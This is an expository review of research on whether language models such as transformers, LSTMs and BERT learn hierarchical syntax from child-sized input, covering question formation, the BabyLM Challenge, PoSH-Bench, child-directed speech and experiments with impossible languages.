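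A network can contain both a rule based on sentence structure and a linear rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained transformer that scored 30 percent and disabled some of its attention heads. Depending on which heads they disabled, the remaining network scored 100 percent, following the structural rule, or 0 percent, following the linear one. They could still find both smaller networks late in training. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the structural rule to the training data, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the linear rule.

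### Why predicting every word might favor hierarchy

The first-auxiliary rule looks simpler than the main-auxiliary rule, so it is surprising that longer training leads networks away from it. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that it is simpler only for a learner that handles only questions. A learner that has to predict every word must account for whole sentences, and a hierarchical grammar may do that more simply.

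They tested the idea on a simpler task, continuing "my zebra by the yaks" with "swims" or "swim". Like Perfors and colleagues before them, they used Bayes' rule to compare grammars. For a grammar G and a set of sentence patterns D,

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G).

The first factor on the right measures how well the grammar fits, and is high if the grammar gives most of its probability to patterns that occur. The second measures simplicity. With the settings they mainly used, each additional category or rule at least halves it.

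A hierarchical grammar can describe a noun phrase once and use the description for both subjects and objects. A linear grammar builds a sentence strictly from left to right, so it has to repeat much of that description for each position. To produce 180 sentence patterns, 120 of which fit both agreement rules, the hierarchical grammar needed 38 rules and the linear one 63. Ahuja and colleagues used the 120 shared patterns as data, and then repeated the comparison with smaller grammars and only 12 shared patterns. These are the logarithms, where a number closer to zero is better:

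| Grammar | Simplicity (120 patterns) | Fit (120 patterns) | Total (120 patterns) | Total (12 patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| A list of all the patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any word can follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the linear grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one but ranks below it overall because it is much more complex. Transformers trained on sentences with these patterns followed the hierarchical rule almost 100 percent of the time. With 12 patterns, the grammar without any structure ranks highest, and the transformers followed the hierarchical rule about 50 percent of the time, showing no preference for either rule.

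The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from two datasets for one agreement task, and nobody has done the calculation for questions. In the smaller dataset, the hierarchical grammar still scored better than the linear one, but the networks did not tend to generalize according to it. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation and leave open whether the networks contain anything like these grammars.

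### The sentences that decide the outcome

The original design included sentences to copy only to familiarize the networks with relative clauses in subjects. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that these sentences determine which rule a network learns. They trained transformer language models with the same 50 random seeds on each set of training data. All 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule when the sentences to copy included none like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", but the networks strongly favored that rule when all the sentences to copy were of that kind.

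Linguists call this structure center embedding, because the relative clause interrupts the main clause. To predict "does" after "sing", a network must keep track of "walrus". In the other sentences the subject is next to its verb, so a model that predicts each word from the one before it would be enough. The copied sentences don't directly show how to form a question, but they make phrase structure useful, and the networks then apply it to questions.

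Networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule only when most of the copied sentences had center embedding. When only 1 percent did, networks reliably learned the linear rule. If the center-embedded sentences had fewer than five different structures, networks applied the hierarchical rule to those structures but not to new ones. With at least 50 structures, they also applied it to new ones.

Between these extremes, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some networks trained on a mixture of sentences settled on the hierarchical rule and others on the linear one. A third group kept switching between high and low scores until training ended, although their accuracy on the ambiguous sentences remained perfect. All the networks that settled on a rule finished at either 100 or 0 percent. An average of 50 percent could therefore mean that half the networks had learned each rule and none had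 scored near 50 percent.

### Learning to rely on structure

The networks described so far started with no experience of ordinary English. A child who begins to form questions already knows much of her language, and might have learned from it to expect rules based on structure.

In *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, Warstadt and Bowman (2020) tested whether BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text, had acquired a bias toward rules based on sentence structure. They trained it further to classify questions as acceptable or unacceptable, using examples that fit both a structural rule and a linear one. With each of 20 seeds, it classified more than 99 percent of the test pairs according to sentence structure. However, the training examples included crucial questions such as "Has the man who is going seen the cat?", and the linear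 rule was to move the last auxiliary, so the result does not show what BERT would do without crucial questions.

BERT could also have learned the question rule from its original training text. Warstadt and Bowman therefore included a task it would not have learned from any text, deciding whether the verb in a relative clause was in the past tense. BERT mostly relied on structure in this task too. In a fourth task, involving words such as "any", it followed word order.

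BERT's original training text ran to about three billion words, far more than any child hears. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) investigated how much text a network needs before it relies on structure. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on datasets of one million to one billion words, and also tested the public version, which had seen about 30 billion. Their benchmark, MSGS, consists of 20 ambiguous sorting tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence in the first group has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contains the word "the", and no sentence in the second group has either feature. The test sentences have one feature without the other. A score of 1 means the network always sorted by the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always sorted by the surface feature.

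Warstadt and colleagues first checked that the networks could sort by each feature when no other feature competed with it. Most could, even after little training, although two of the four linguistic features required about 100 million words. The networks needed much more training to rely on a linguistic feature when a surface feature worked equally well. Only the network trained on 30 billion words did so with any regularity, and even it often used the surface feature. The others mostly sorted by surface features.

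The weaker networks improved when a few training examples showed which feature was the right one to use. The network trained on a billion words switched when between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the examples were of this kind. Networks trained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3 and 1 percent, and those trained on one million had not switched completely even at 1 percent. If children resembled these networks, they would still favor surface features at the age of ten. But some of the surface features tested, such as capital letters, do not exist in speech, and the networks favored some surface features much more than others. They hardly ever sorted by sentence length, for instance.

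### Networks trained on speech to children

Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on 8.5 million words that adults had said to children, taken from the CHILDES transcripts. A three-year-old is estimated to have heard slightly more than that. They trained ten networks of each design as language models and gave them six versions of each test question. For the statement "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?"

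Only 26 percent of the LSTMs' choices and 27 percent of the transformers' choices were versions that a purely hierarchical rule could produce, even counting the version that leaves the main auxiliary in place, a mistake children often make. Two of the six versions qualified, so choosing at random would have scored slightly higher, at 33 percent. The networks most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" This differs from the correct question only in its first word, so the networks had failed to connect that word with the verb at the end of the sentence.

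In a second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 pairs based on real questions asked of children. They chose the right first word almost every time for questions like those in training. When the linear and hierarchical rules gave different questions, the networks followed the linear rule more often. With some pairs of auxiliaries they followed neither rule and usually put the same word first, wherever it stood in the statement. Training the networks on all the speech beforehand helped the LSTMs a little but made the transformers worse.

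These results show that a learner can predict child-directed speech well without forming questions as children do. Yedetore and colleagues go further, favoring the view that learners need a built-in hierarchical bias. They argue that LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners of language available, so these models would probably have found the rule if the speech had contained clear evidence for it.

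The experiments with artificial sentences weaken that inference. The transformers in those experiments had no built-in hierarchy, and whether they found the rule depended on how they were trained and how many center-embedded sentences they saw. Sentences in CHILDES average only five words, so center embedding is probably rare there. The failure may therefore be due to either the speech or the networks. Ahuja and colleagues also mention a conflicting result from Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen, who found that training on CHILDES did give transformers a hierarchical bias, and that it took far less text than training on Wikipedia. Newer tests, including PoSH-Bench by Yang and colleagues, also cover questions of this kind.

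### Choosing a network to stand in for a child

The claim in the title *Transformers Generalize Linearly* turned out to be true of shallow transformers trained briefly with one particular objective, not of transformers in general. Later successes in getting transformers to generalize by sentence structure are just as specific, since they depend on a suitable depth, a suitable mixture of training sentences and often a lucky random seed.

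A researcher could get either answer by choosing the network's settings. This matters little for an existence proof, which needs only one success. But to support a claim about what children need, she has to justify the settings by what is known about children, not by whether the network succeeds.

Yedetore and colleagues propose that the training data should resemble what children hear, the training task should resemble something children do, and the test should examine how a question relates to the corresponding statement. They know of no experiment that fully meets both of the last two requirements. Predicting words is a plausible part of understanding speech, but a language model can do it without relating questions to statements. Turning statements into questions tests that relation directly, but nobody teaches children to talk by giving them statements paired with questions. McCoy and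 colleagues thought it more realistic for a learner to form the statement and the question from the same underlying meaning.

As a training objective, language modeling seems closer to how children learn, which favors the experiments in which networks generalized by sentence structure. But the long training in those experiments is less realistic. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks for 300,000 steps, which took them through the same 100,000 examples 24 times, and children do not hear their input repeated like this. Murty and colleagues did not test whether long training would have the same effect with less data or with natural language.

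Practically all children who learn English end up with the main-auxiliary rule, despite differences in what they hear, so a good model of children should learn it with nearly every random seed. A design that learns the rule with three seeds out of five shows that it can be learned, but does not explain why children learn it so reliably. The model should also make the same mistakes as children while learning, leaving in an extra auxiliary fairly often and almost never deleting the wrong one.

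## Networks trained on as much language as a child hears

Anyone who uses a network to stand in for a child has to decide how much language to train it on, and what kind. Yang and colleagues collected three published estimates of how many words children have heard by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. The highest figure is ten times the lowest, yet practically all children learn the grammar of their language. If some children learn it from six million words, a network that needs fifty million to do the same has had a large advantage.

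### What counts as realistic input

A realistic corpus should include some written text. Young children cannot read, which is a reason to train networks only on transcripts of speech, but adults read to them, often from a very early age, and the sentences in picture books can be richer than those in conversation. A review by Bazin and colleagues found little agreement about how much written text to include. Speech makes up all of the CHILDES text that Yedetore and colleagues used, about three-quarters of the corpora that Yang and colleagues built for five-year-olds, and 58 percent of the current BabyLM corpus. These figures count film subtitles as speech.

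Researchers also disagree about how much overheard speech matters compared with speech addressed to the child. A sentence on television may teach her less than the same sentence from a parent who is pointing at something. On the other hand, one study found that adults among the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia say very little to young children directly. There is also a limited amount of child-directed speech to train networks on. The BabyLM corpus has 29 million words from CHILDES, but some of those are the children's own. When Yang and colleagues left out the children's utterances, they had about 9 million words.

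A child hears most sentences once, whereas a network usually goes through its training text several times. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train networks on child-sized corpora, did not at first limit the number of passes. They argued that people remember what they have heard and can go on learning from the memory. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers gave no evidence for this. In 2025 the organizers limited training to the equivalent of ten passes through a corpus of the maximum size, since dozens or hundreds of repetitions are not realistic. Yang and colleagues allowed about a hundred passes through their smallest corpus, although training ended earlier if a network stopped improving.

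### The BabyLM Challenge

Large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much text as a child, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). The challenge, a competition that began in 2023, was meant to reduce that figure. Entrants may use any design and any text, up to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another, so some train on text unlike what a child hears. Two-thirds of the training text for GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, came from collections of educational material outside the BabyLM corpus, and only about 10 percent was child-directed speech. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the smaller track used no child-directed speech.

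GPT-BERT was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words from the words on either side. Networks trained to fill in words have done better than GPT-2, which only predicts the next word. The 2023 winner, one of these networks, scored 80 percent on the minimal pairs of BLiMP after training on 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 75 percent after training on 100 million. Bazin and colleagues doubt that filling in words is a good model of what speakers learn, because speakers have to produce sentences, and a network trained only to fill gaps is not built to do that.

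The limit on repeated passes seems to have lowered scores. The 2023 winner scored 80 percent on BLiMP in the smaller track and 85 percent in the larger one, while the 2025 winners on language tasks scored 71 and 77 percent. The comparison is rough, since the organizers choose winners by their average over many tests. But *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks improved with more passes in 2024, so part of the earlier success probably came from repetition that no child gets.

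Many entrants have tried to imitate childhood by presenting simple sentences before complex ones. Ordering the text by hand has not consistently helped, and changes to the network's design or training objective have helped more. A network can also do well on language tasks without closely resembling people. In 2025 the organizers added a score for human likeness, based on measures such as whether a network has trouble with the same words as human readers and learns words in the same order as children. In the 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks scored 58.3 on those tasks and 8.4 for human likeness. The winner on human likeness scored 53.2 on language tasks and 31.5 for human likeness.

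The latest results are still below human performance. An individual person scores close to 90 percent on the English BLiMP test, while the best score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75 percent at the time of *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a network trained on 10 million words that scored 72 percent, ranking eighth of 127 entries on that test. The official GPT-2 baseline scored 65 percent.

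A high BLiMP score is also weak evidence of how a network generalizes. MSGS tests whether networks sort sentences by linguistic or surface features, and a score of 1 means always relying on the linguistic feature. The 2023 winner scored 0.10 after training on 100 million words and −0.01 after 10 million. Most other entries scored below zero.

Earlier rounds used only English, but in 2026 the organizers added a track that includes Dutch and Chinese. Its training text comes from *BabyBabelLM* (2026), a collection that aims to provide the equivalent of 100 million English words for each of 45 languages. Only some of the languages have that much so far, and the Dutch text contains very little speech.

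### Four tests at a child's scale

Yang and colleagues designed PoSH-Bench for four phenomena that linguists have used to argue that the stimulus is poor:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Can the man the boy did see explain? | Did the man the boy see can explain? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
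| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

Binding is the relation between a word such as "himself" and the person it refers to, who normally has to be mentioned in the same clause. The last row tests the restriction on shortening "want to", which rules out "wanna" when "who" refers to the person who would laugh. The benchmark divides the four phenomena into nine sets of 500 minimal pairs, all generated from templates. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in more than 90 percent of the pairs in every set, so the pairs seem sound.

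Yang and colleagues built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, to match low, middle and high estimates of how much a five-year-old has heard, and one of 100 million words for an older child. They made two versions of each of the three smaller corpora, one with the direct evidence for the rules and one without it. They could do this only for questions and binding, because they found no direct evidence for the other two rules. They removed every question whose subject contained a relative clause (0.22 percent of sentences) and every sentence in which a word like "himself" followed two or more nouns or pronouns (0.07 percent). They then checked samples of 1,000 suspicious sentences by hand and found none that they should have removed for questions and six for binding. For comparison, they also trained networks on Wikipedia text of the same four sizes.

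They trained three kinds of learner on each corpus: a transformer of the GPT-2 design, an LSTM and a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. These are the percentages of pairs in which each learner preferred the acceptable sentence, after training on 10 million words without the direct evidence:

| | Transformer | LSTM | 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68 | 75 | 58 |
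| Questions | 56 | 53 | 61 |
| Binding | 53 | 50 | 45 |
| "Wanna" | 78 | 65 | 77 |

Guessing would score 50 percent. The transformer scored higher than that on all four phenomena, but the 5-gram model beat it on questions and nearly matched it on "wanna". To see what is wrong with "Did the man the boy see can explain?", a learner has to connect "can" with "Did", and the two words are too far apart to fit in the five-word sequences a 5-gram model uses. Its 61 percent on questions must come from local combinations of words, as the two-word model's success did in Reali and Christiansen's experiment. The transformer did better than the 5-gram model when both trained on the version with direct evidence, but only by 55 percent to 52.

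More text helped transformers with some phenomena and not others:

| | 10 million, removed | 10 million, kept | 50 million, removed | 50 million, kept | 100 million, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68 | 68 | 72 | 76 | 82 |
| Questions | 56 | 55 | 54 | 54 | 52 |
| Binding | 53 | 53 | 65 | 62 | 73 |
| "Wanna" | 78 | 65 | 85 | 75 | 92 |

The transformers never scored far above chance on questions. At 100 million words, they scored 58 percent when the relative clause had the form "who did read the book" and no better than chance on the other two forms. But the corpora differed in content as well as size. Child-directed speech makes up 40 percent of the smallest corpus but only 9 percent of the largest, which is mostly written text and includes 22 million words of short stories written by an AI model. GPT-2, which has the same design but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored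 79 percent on questions.

Keeping the direct evidence made no consistent difference. This bears on how many crucial questions a learner needs, which linguists could not answer in 2002. If 0.22 percent of sentences were crucial questions, the 10-million-word corpus contained about 3,000 and the 100-million-word corpus about 25,000. The true numbers are smaller, because Yang and colleagues deliberately removed too many sentences rather than too few. Still, they are probably well above the 750 that Pullum and Scholz suggested might be enough, and the transformers did not learn the rule from them. A lack of direct evidence therefore can't fully explain the failure, which is at least partly due to the learner.

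### Adding biases to the network

If an ordinary transformer is a poor learner, a suitable bias might improve it. Yang and colleagues tried three such biases in a small transformer trained on 10 million words of text.

One was a weak preference for nested structure. Before the network saw any English, they trained it for 2,000 steps on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later. To predict such strings, the network must learn to keep track of which brackets are still open, much as a reader has to remember the subject of a sentence while reading a relative clause.

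Another was a stronger bias toward sentence structure. They ran a parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations in a sentence, over the training text. During training they pushed the network to direct its attention according to how close words are in the parser's analysis as well as in the text. A child with this bias would have to know or infer such relations from the start.

The third bias has nothing to do with grammar in particular. The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that young children learn language well partly because they can't remember much at once, so they concentrate on small stretches of speech. To imitate this, Yang and colleagues reduced the attention that the network paid to distant words. When the network processes a word, it gives each earlier word a score for relevance. They changed the score to

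relevance − rᵗ × distance,

where distance is the number of positions between the two words, t counts the passes through the training text and r was 0.6. The penalty is strong at first and shrinks with each pass. By the tenth it has only about 1 percent of its original strength, so the network can use the whole context.

On BLiMP and two other general tests of grammar, the network guided by the parser did best, followed by those with the shrinking penalty. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The parser's guidance helped with questions and binding but not with islands, where a combination of the brackets and the shrinking penalty did help. None of the biases helped with everything, and even a network with access to grammatical analyses did not reach a child's level.

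Yang and colleagues suggest that children may need several biases working together, or that other ways of building in the same biases would work better. They tried only one version of each bias, with one group of settings, so their results are weak grounds for ruling any of them out. The results do show that a network can improve on a broad test like BLiMP without improving on the cases that nativists care about.

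### Above chance, or as good as a child

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn hierarchical regularities from as many words as a child hears, without direct evidence, and that innate syntax is therefore not the only possible way to acquire such knowledge. They accept that networks learn less efficiently than children and that more human-like learning would require biases that their study did not test. Bazin and colleagues discuss these results and those from BabyLM, and conclude that networks trained on realistic amounts of text have not refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

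The two readings use different standards. Yang and colleagues ask whether a network scores above chance. Bazin and colleagues look for a score of around 90 percent on BLiMP, close to an adult's. They defend the comparison with adults by citing evidence that by age five, children process sentences much as adults do.

A score above chance shows only that the training text contains some cue that goes with the right answer. The 5-gram model scored above chance on questions, islands and "wanna", although it cannot represent phrases. Averages can also mislead. The transformer trained on 10 million words averaged 53 percent on binding, but it scored 61 percent on one half of the test and 45 percent, which is below chance, on the other.

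The statistical tests also make small differences look more reliable than they are. They treat 500 pairs as independent evidence, but pairs from one template are so alike that a learner may get most of them right or wrong for the same reason. At 50 million words, the 5-gram model scored 75 percent on "wanna" when trained without the direct evidence for questions and binding, and 6 percent when trained with it, though hardly any of the sentences that changed can have concerned "wanna". Presumably a few word counts determined the results for hundreds of pairs.

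Matching a child is a more meaningful standard, but it is hard to apply. In the studies that Yang and colleagues cite, children up to about four and a half formed 38 percent of their questions correctly, and children up to nearly six formed 80 percent correctly. On binding, children were right 58 percent of the time at four and 89 percent at six. The children had to produce a question or act out a sentence with toys, whereas the networks only had to rank two sentences, so a three-year-old who forms 38 percent of her questions correctly is not doing worse than a network that picks the better of two questions 56 percent of the time. The trends are easier to compare, and on questions the children improved greatly while the networks did not improve at all.

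An existence proof needs only one success, so requiring a score of 90 percent across a whole benchmark is also stricter than necessary. But to count as a success, the network would have to follow the disputed rule in sentences where simpler strategies give the wrong answer.

Binding comes closest to meeting this requirement. On the set of pairs that includes "The boy said the girl likes herself", transformers scored 80 percent after 50 million words without direct evidence, and 91 percent after 100 million words with it. The 5-gram model scored below 40 percent at both sizes. However, a network could do well on this set by matching "herself" with the nearest noun before it, which is a linear rule. In the other binding set, the nearest noun is the right match in sentences like "The boy said that Tom's sister likes herself", but the wrong one in sentences like "The girl said that the man who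 met the woman likes himself". A network that always chose the nearest noun would score about 50 percent on an even mixture of the two. The transformers scored 50 percent at 50 million words and 55 percent at 100 million.

The best scores on islands and "wanna" could have similar explanations. After 10 million words, transformers scored 94 percent on the island set, which has pairs such as "What did the girl see that he likes?" and "What did the girl see whether he likes?" But "that" is much more common than "whether", and the 5-gram model scored 77 percent. In the "wanna" pairs, a network might reject "Who do you wanna laugh?" because "laugh" has no object for "who" to stand for. It would then wrongly reject "Who do you want to laugh?" as well. Crossing the two factors, as Wilcox, Futrell and Levy did for gaps, would have separated these possibilities.

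This evidence doesn't prove that the networks lack the rules, but the scores aren't enough to show that they extracted hierarchical regularities. Bazin and colleagues are right that these experiments don't refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The experiments also add little support for it, because all the networks that Yang and colleagues trained, including those with added biases, learned by predicting the next word. In the BabyLM Challenge, networks with other training objectives have scored considerably higher on BLiMP after the same amount of text.

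### Does child-directed speech make a difference?

Bazin and colleagues also argue that networks and children must learn language differently. If a network learned as a child does, they reason, training it on the kind of language children hear should affect how well it learns. But changing the share of child-directed speech, or of speech in general, in the training data has had no consistent effect.

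In 2021, Philip Huebner and colleagues found that networks trained on English child-directed speech could outperform networks trained on as much Wikipedia text. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison in English, French and German with two training objectives and three tests, and the results varied. In one comparison, GPT-2 scored 61 percent on BLiMP, a test of grammar, whether it was trained on child-directed speech from CHILDES or on Wikipedia. These networks were trained on only 4.3 million words, though, and learned so little that an advantage for either kind of text would have been hard to detect. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) reports that child-directed speech improved grammatical judgments in networks trained on a single language,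 English or French, while Wikipedia was better for tasks that depend on meaning.

On PoSH-Bench, transformers trained on the child-like corpora had higher average scores than those trained on Wikipedia at 10, 50 and 100 million words, but much of the difference comes from "wanna", a word that hardly ever appears in Wikipedia. On the other three phenomena taken together, neither kind of text was consistently better. Yang and colleagues write that the child-like corpora led to better results on questions, but in their data the transformers trained on Wikipedia scored higher on questions at every corpus size, with 60 percent against 52 percent at 100 million words.

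The conclusion assumes that child-directed speech helps children learn grammar, and the evidence on this is mixed. Bazin and colleagues cite studies of children learning English in which speech addressed to the child mattered and overheard speech had little effect. But at least some of those studies measured vocabulary, while the networks were tested on grammar.

Even if child-directed speech does help children with grammar, the help may come from things a transcript leaves out, such as the parent looking at the child, pointing at things and waiting for an answer. Bazin and colleagues consider the possibility that children respond to something in their input that networks can't pick up, for example whether the speaker is a parent, and they count this as another difference between the two learners. But nobody gave the networks that information, and whether the words were addressed to a child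 or an adult might matter just as little to a child who had only the words.

To show that children and networks learn differently, researchers would have to compare how each responds to the same change in input. They can't replace a child's input with Wikipedia text, but they can study communities, such as the Tsimane, where adults seldom speak to young children. If Tsimane children master the grammar of their language as early as other children do, then children would resemble networks in not depending on child-directed speech to learn grammar.

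## Whether networks learn impossible languages as easily as real ones

Researchers can also compare networks with children by asking what each fails to learn. In 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that programs such as ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Critics who share this view conclude that such programs have nothing to teach linguists. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

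1. Human beings cannot acquire certain languages.
2. Networks acquire those languages as readily as real ones.
3. A learner that finds both kinds equally easy cannot explain why people speak only one of them.
4. So networks tell us nothing about why human languages are the way they are.

The comparison with epicycles makes a similar complaint, but researchers can test premise 2 directly by training networks on invented languages.

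### Impossible, unattested and implausible languages

An impossible language is an artificial language with rules that linguists think no human language could follow. The usual example is a rule that counts words, such as one that puts "not" after the third word of every sentence. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, note that no language has a rule that requires counting past two.

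A language can be unattested, meaning that nobody speaks it, without being impossible. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) imagine a version of English in which speakers say every sentence four times in a row. The absence of such a language is weak evidence about how children learn. Other languages are merely implausible because they go against a strong tendency. For example, languages that put the verb before the object, as English does, overwhelmingly have prepositions, so an English with "the house in" instead of "in the house" would be unusual. Such a language may be rare because of history or because it makes communication harder, even if children could learn it.

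Ziv and colleagues reserve the word "impossible" for languages that violate innate biases specific to language. This definition is hard to apply, since linguists disagree about whether such biases exist. Most experimenters therefore use languages so strange that nobody would call them possible.

### Three unnatural versions of English

Chomsky and his co-authors cited a single experiment when they made their claim in 2023. In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained LSTMs on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. They put a marker at a random point in each sentence and changed what followed it. In one version, they reversed the remaining words, so that "The man whose dog barks likes apples" became "The man whose dog [marker] apples likes barks". In another, they inserted a random word 23 times before the sentence continued. In a third, they replaced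 every later word with a different one, using a fixed random list.

They then tested whether the networks made verbs agree with subjects on the other side of the marker. In the version with repeated words, they made the test harder by repeating the wrong form of the verb, as in "The dog [marker] bark bark … bark barks". The networks were right 79.3 percent of the time in both ordinary English and the version with reversal, 73.2 percent with repetition and 75.6 percent with replaced words. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the networks had no bias towards the kinds of grammar found in human languages.

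However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The averages came from only four or five training runs, and those for the repeated words were so uncertain that a true gap of ten points might not have been statistically significant. The test also came after 40 passes through the text, so it could not show whether the networks had taken longer to learn the unnatural versions.

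### Shuffling, reversing and counting

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, looked at the course of learning as well as its outcome. They rewrote the BabyLM corpus in more than a dozen ways and trained five networks of the GPT-2 design on each version. The main types of language were these:

| Language | Rule | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes |
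|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | messy He bookshelf his cleans very |
| Shuffle by length | One fixed order for all sentences of the same length | his bookshelf He very cleans messy |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering within each group of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Odd and even | Every other word first, then the rest | He his messy cleans very bookshelf |
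| Partial reversal | Reverse everything after a marker | He cleans his [marker] bookshelf messy very |
| Full reversal | Reverse the whole sentence | bookshelf messy very his cleans He |
| Counting | Show the verb's number four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf [singular] |

For simplicity, the table shows whole words being moved, but all the shuffles and reversals in the experiment moved tokens, so they could split a word such as "bookshelf". Each type had a control as close to English as possible. For the counting language, the control put the number marker right after the verb, as in "He clean [singular] his very messy bookshelf".

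To measure learning, Kallini and colleagues used perplexity on sentences the networks had not seen:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per token).

A network with a perplexity of 50 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Plotting perplexity against training time gives a learning curve, which falls faster and further for a language that is easier to learn.

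English and the other controls had the lowest curves. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the shuffles by length. Local shuffles were easier, and they got easier as the groups got smaller. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the counting languages almost matched theirs.

Perplexity averages over every token, so trouble with a single marker hardly affects it. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured the surprisal of the markers themselves, and found that surprisal was lowest in the control language throughout training. Networks trained on the counting languages also learned to expect markers in the right place, but less well. When the researchers swapped internal states between sentences with singular and plural subjects, they found that all these networks tracked the subject's number in much the same way, though the control networks learned to do so sooner.

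These results contradict the claim of "equal facility", at least for this design. But the differences were smallest for the counting languages, which break the kind of rule linguists care most about.

### Information locality

Kallini and colleagues suggest that the networks learned English more easily than the impossible languages because of information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. In "She poured hot coffee into a cup", the word "hot" makes "coffee" more likely, and "coffee" comes next. The odd-and-even rule turns the sentence into "She hot into cup poured coffee a", where three words separate "hot" from "coffee". Full reversal gives "cup a into coffee hot poured She", which keeps the two words side by side. This may be why networks learn reversed English fairly easily.

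Human languages also tend to keep related words close together, perhaps because people process speech as it arrives and can't hold much of it in mind. If so, networks and people share a bias that isn't specific to grammar. But then the experiment may have shown only that networks find languages harder to learn when related words are moved apart, not that they find ungrammatical rules harder to learn.

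Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, dismiss the two hardest types of shuffle. They argue that a random shuffle has no order to learn, and that a shuffle by length amounts to a separate language for every sentence length, which any learner would find harder than one language. A shuffle by length is even harder for a network that reads from left to right, because it does not know the sentence's length, and therefore which order applies, until the sentence ends.

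The counting languages look like a better test, but Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that they differ from their control in two ways. The marker's position depends on counting, and the marker is also further from the verb. Real languages often link words that are far apart, but they do so by phrase structure. Hunter proposes comparing two languages that both separate the marker from the verb:

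- **Counting:** He clean it with a big [singular] red broom.
- **Phrase structure:** He clean it [singular] with a big red broom.

The phrase-structure rule puts the marker after the verb's object, however long the object is. If networks learned this rule more easily than the counting rule, they would have the same bias that linguists attribute to people. Hunter warns that such a corpus would be hard to build, because linguists disagree about the structure of some sentences and the right position for the marker would be hard to find automatically.

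### Twelve languages, then nine

English might be a special case, so other researchers repeated the experiment with more languages. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks on translations of the same sentences into 12 languages. The English text had about ten million words. They compared each language with nine shuffled or reversed versions of itself. In 11 of the 12, the real language had lower perplexity than every altered version at every stage they measured. The exception was Italian, where the version with neighboring tokens swapped had slightly lower perplexity than the real language, but the difference could have been due to chance. The advantage of the real languages shrank as training continued.

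Ziv and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from nine languages and six kinds of alteration. Networks learned the real language more easily on average in 28 of 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance. Swapping neighboring words usually made a language harder to learn. But fully reversing every sentence made learning no harder in seven of the nine languages, and swapping each sentence's first and third words also made it no harder in seven.

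Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of alterations. Swapping two words near the start of a sentence changes very little, and reversing the whole sentence keeps neighboring words together. Ziv and colleagues also recorded only which curve was lower on average, so a tiny gap counted as much as a large one. Judging by the computing time they report, they trained only one network on each version.

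They also note technical differences. For example, they used whole words as tokens, whereas the earlier experiments used pieces of words, which shuffling could separate. Part of the difficulty in those experiments may therefore have come from words being broken up. Ziv and colleagues reply that if learning curves explained which languages exist, the result should not depend on such details. This is a fair criticism of the method, whichever result is right.

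Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 network ended training with an average prediction error of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on a reversed version. That gap is far larger than earlier studies suggest, and it rests on one training run for each language. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2026), Ziv, Lan and colleagues used a smaller transformer and found that partial reversal made English, Italian and Russian harder to learn, but exchanging the first and third words made all four tested languages easier.

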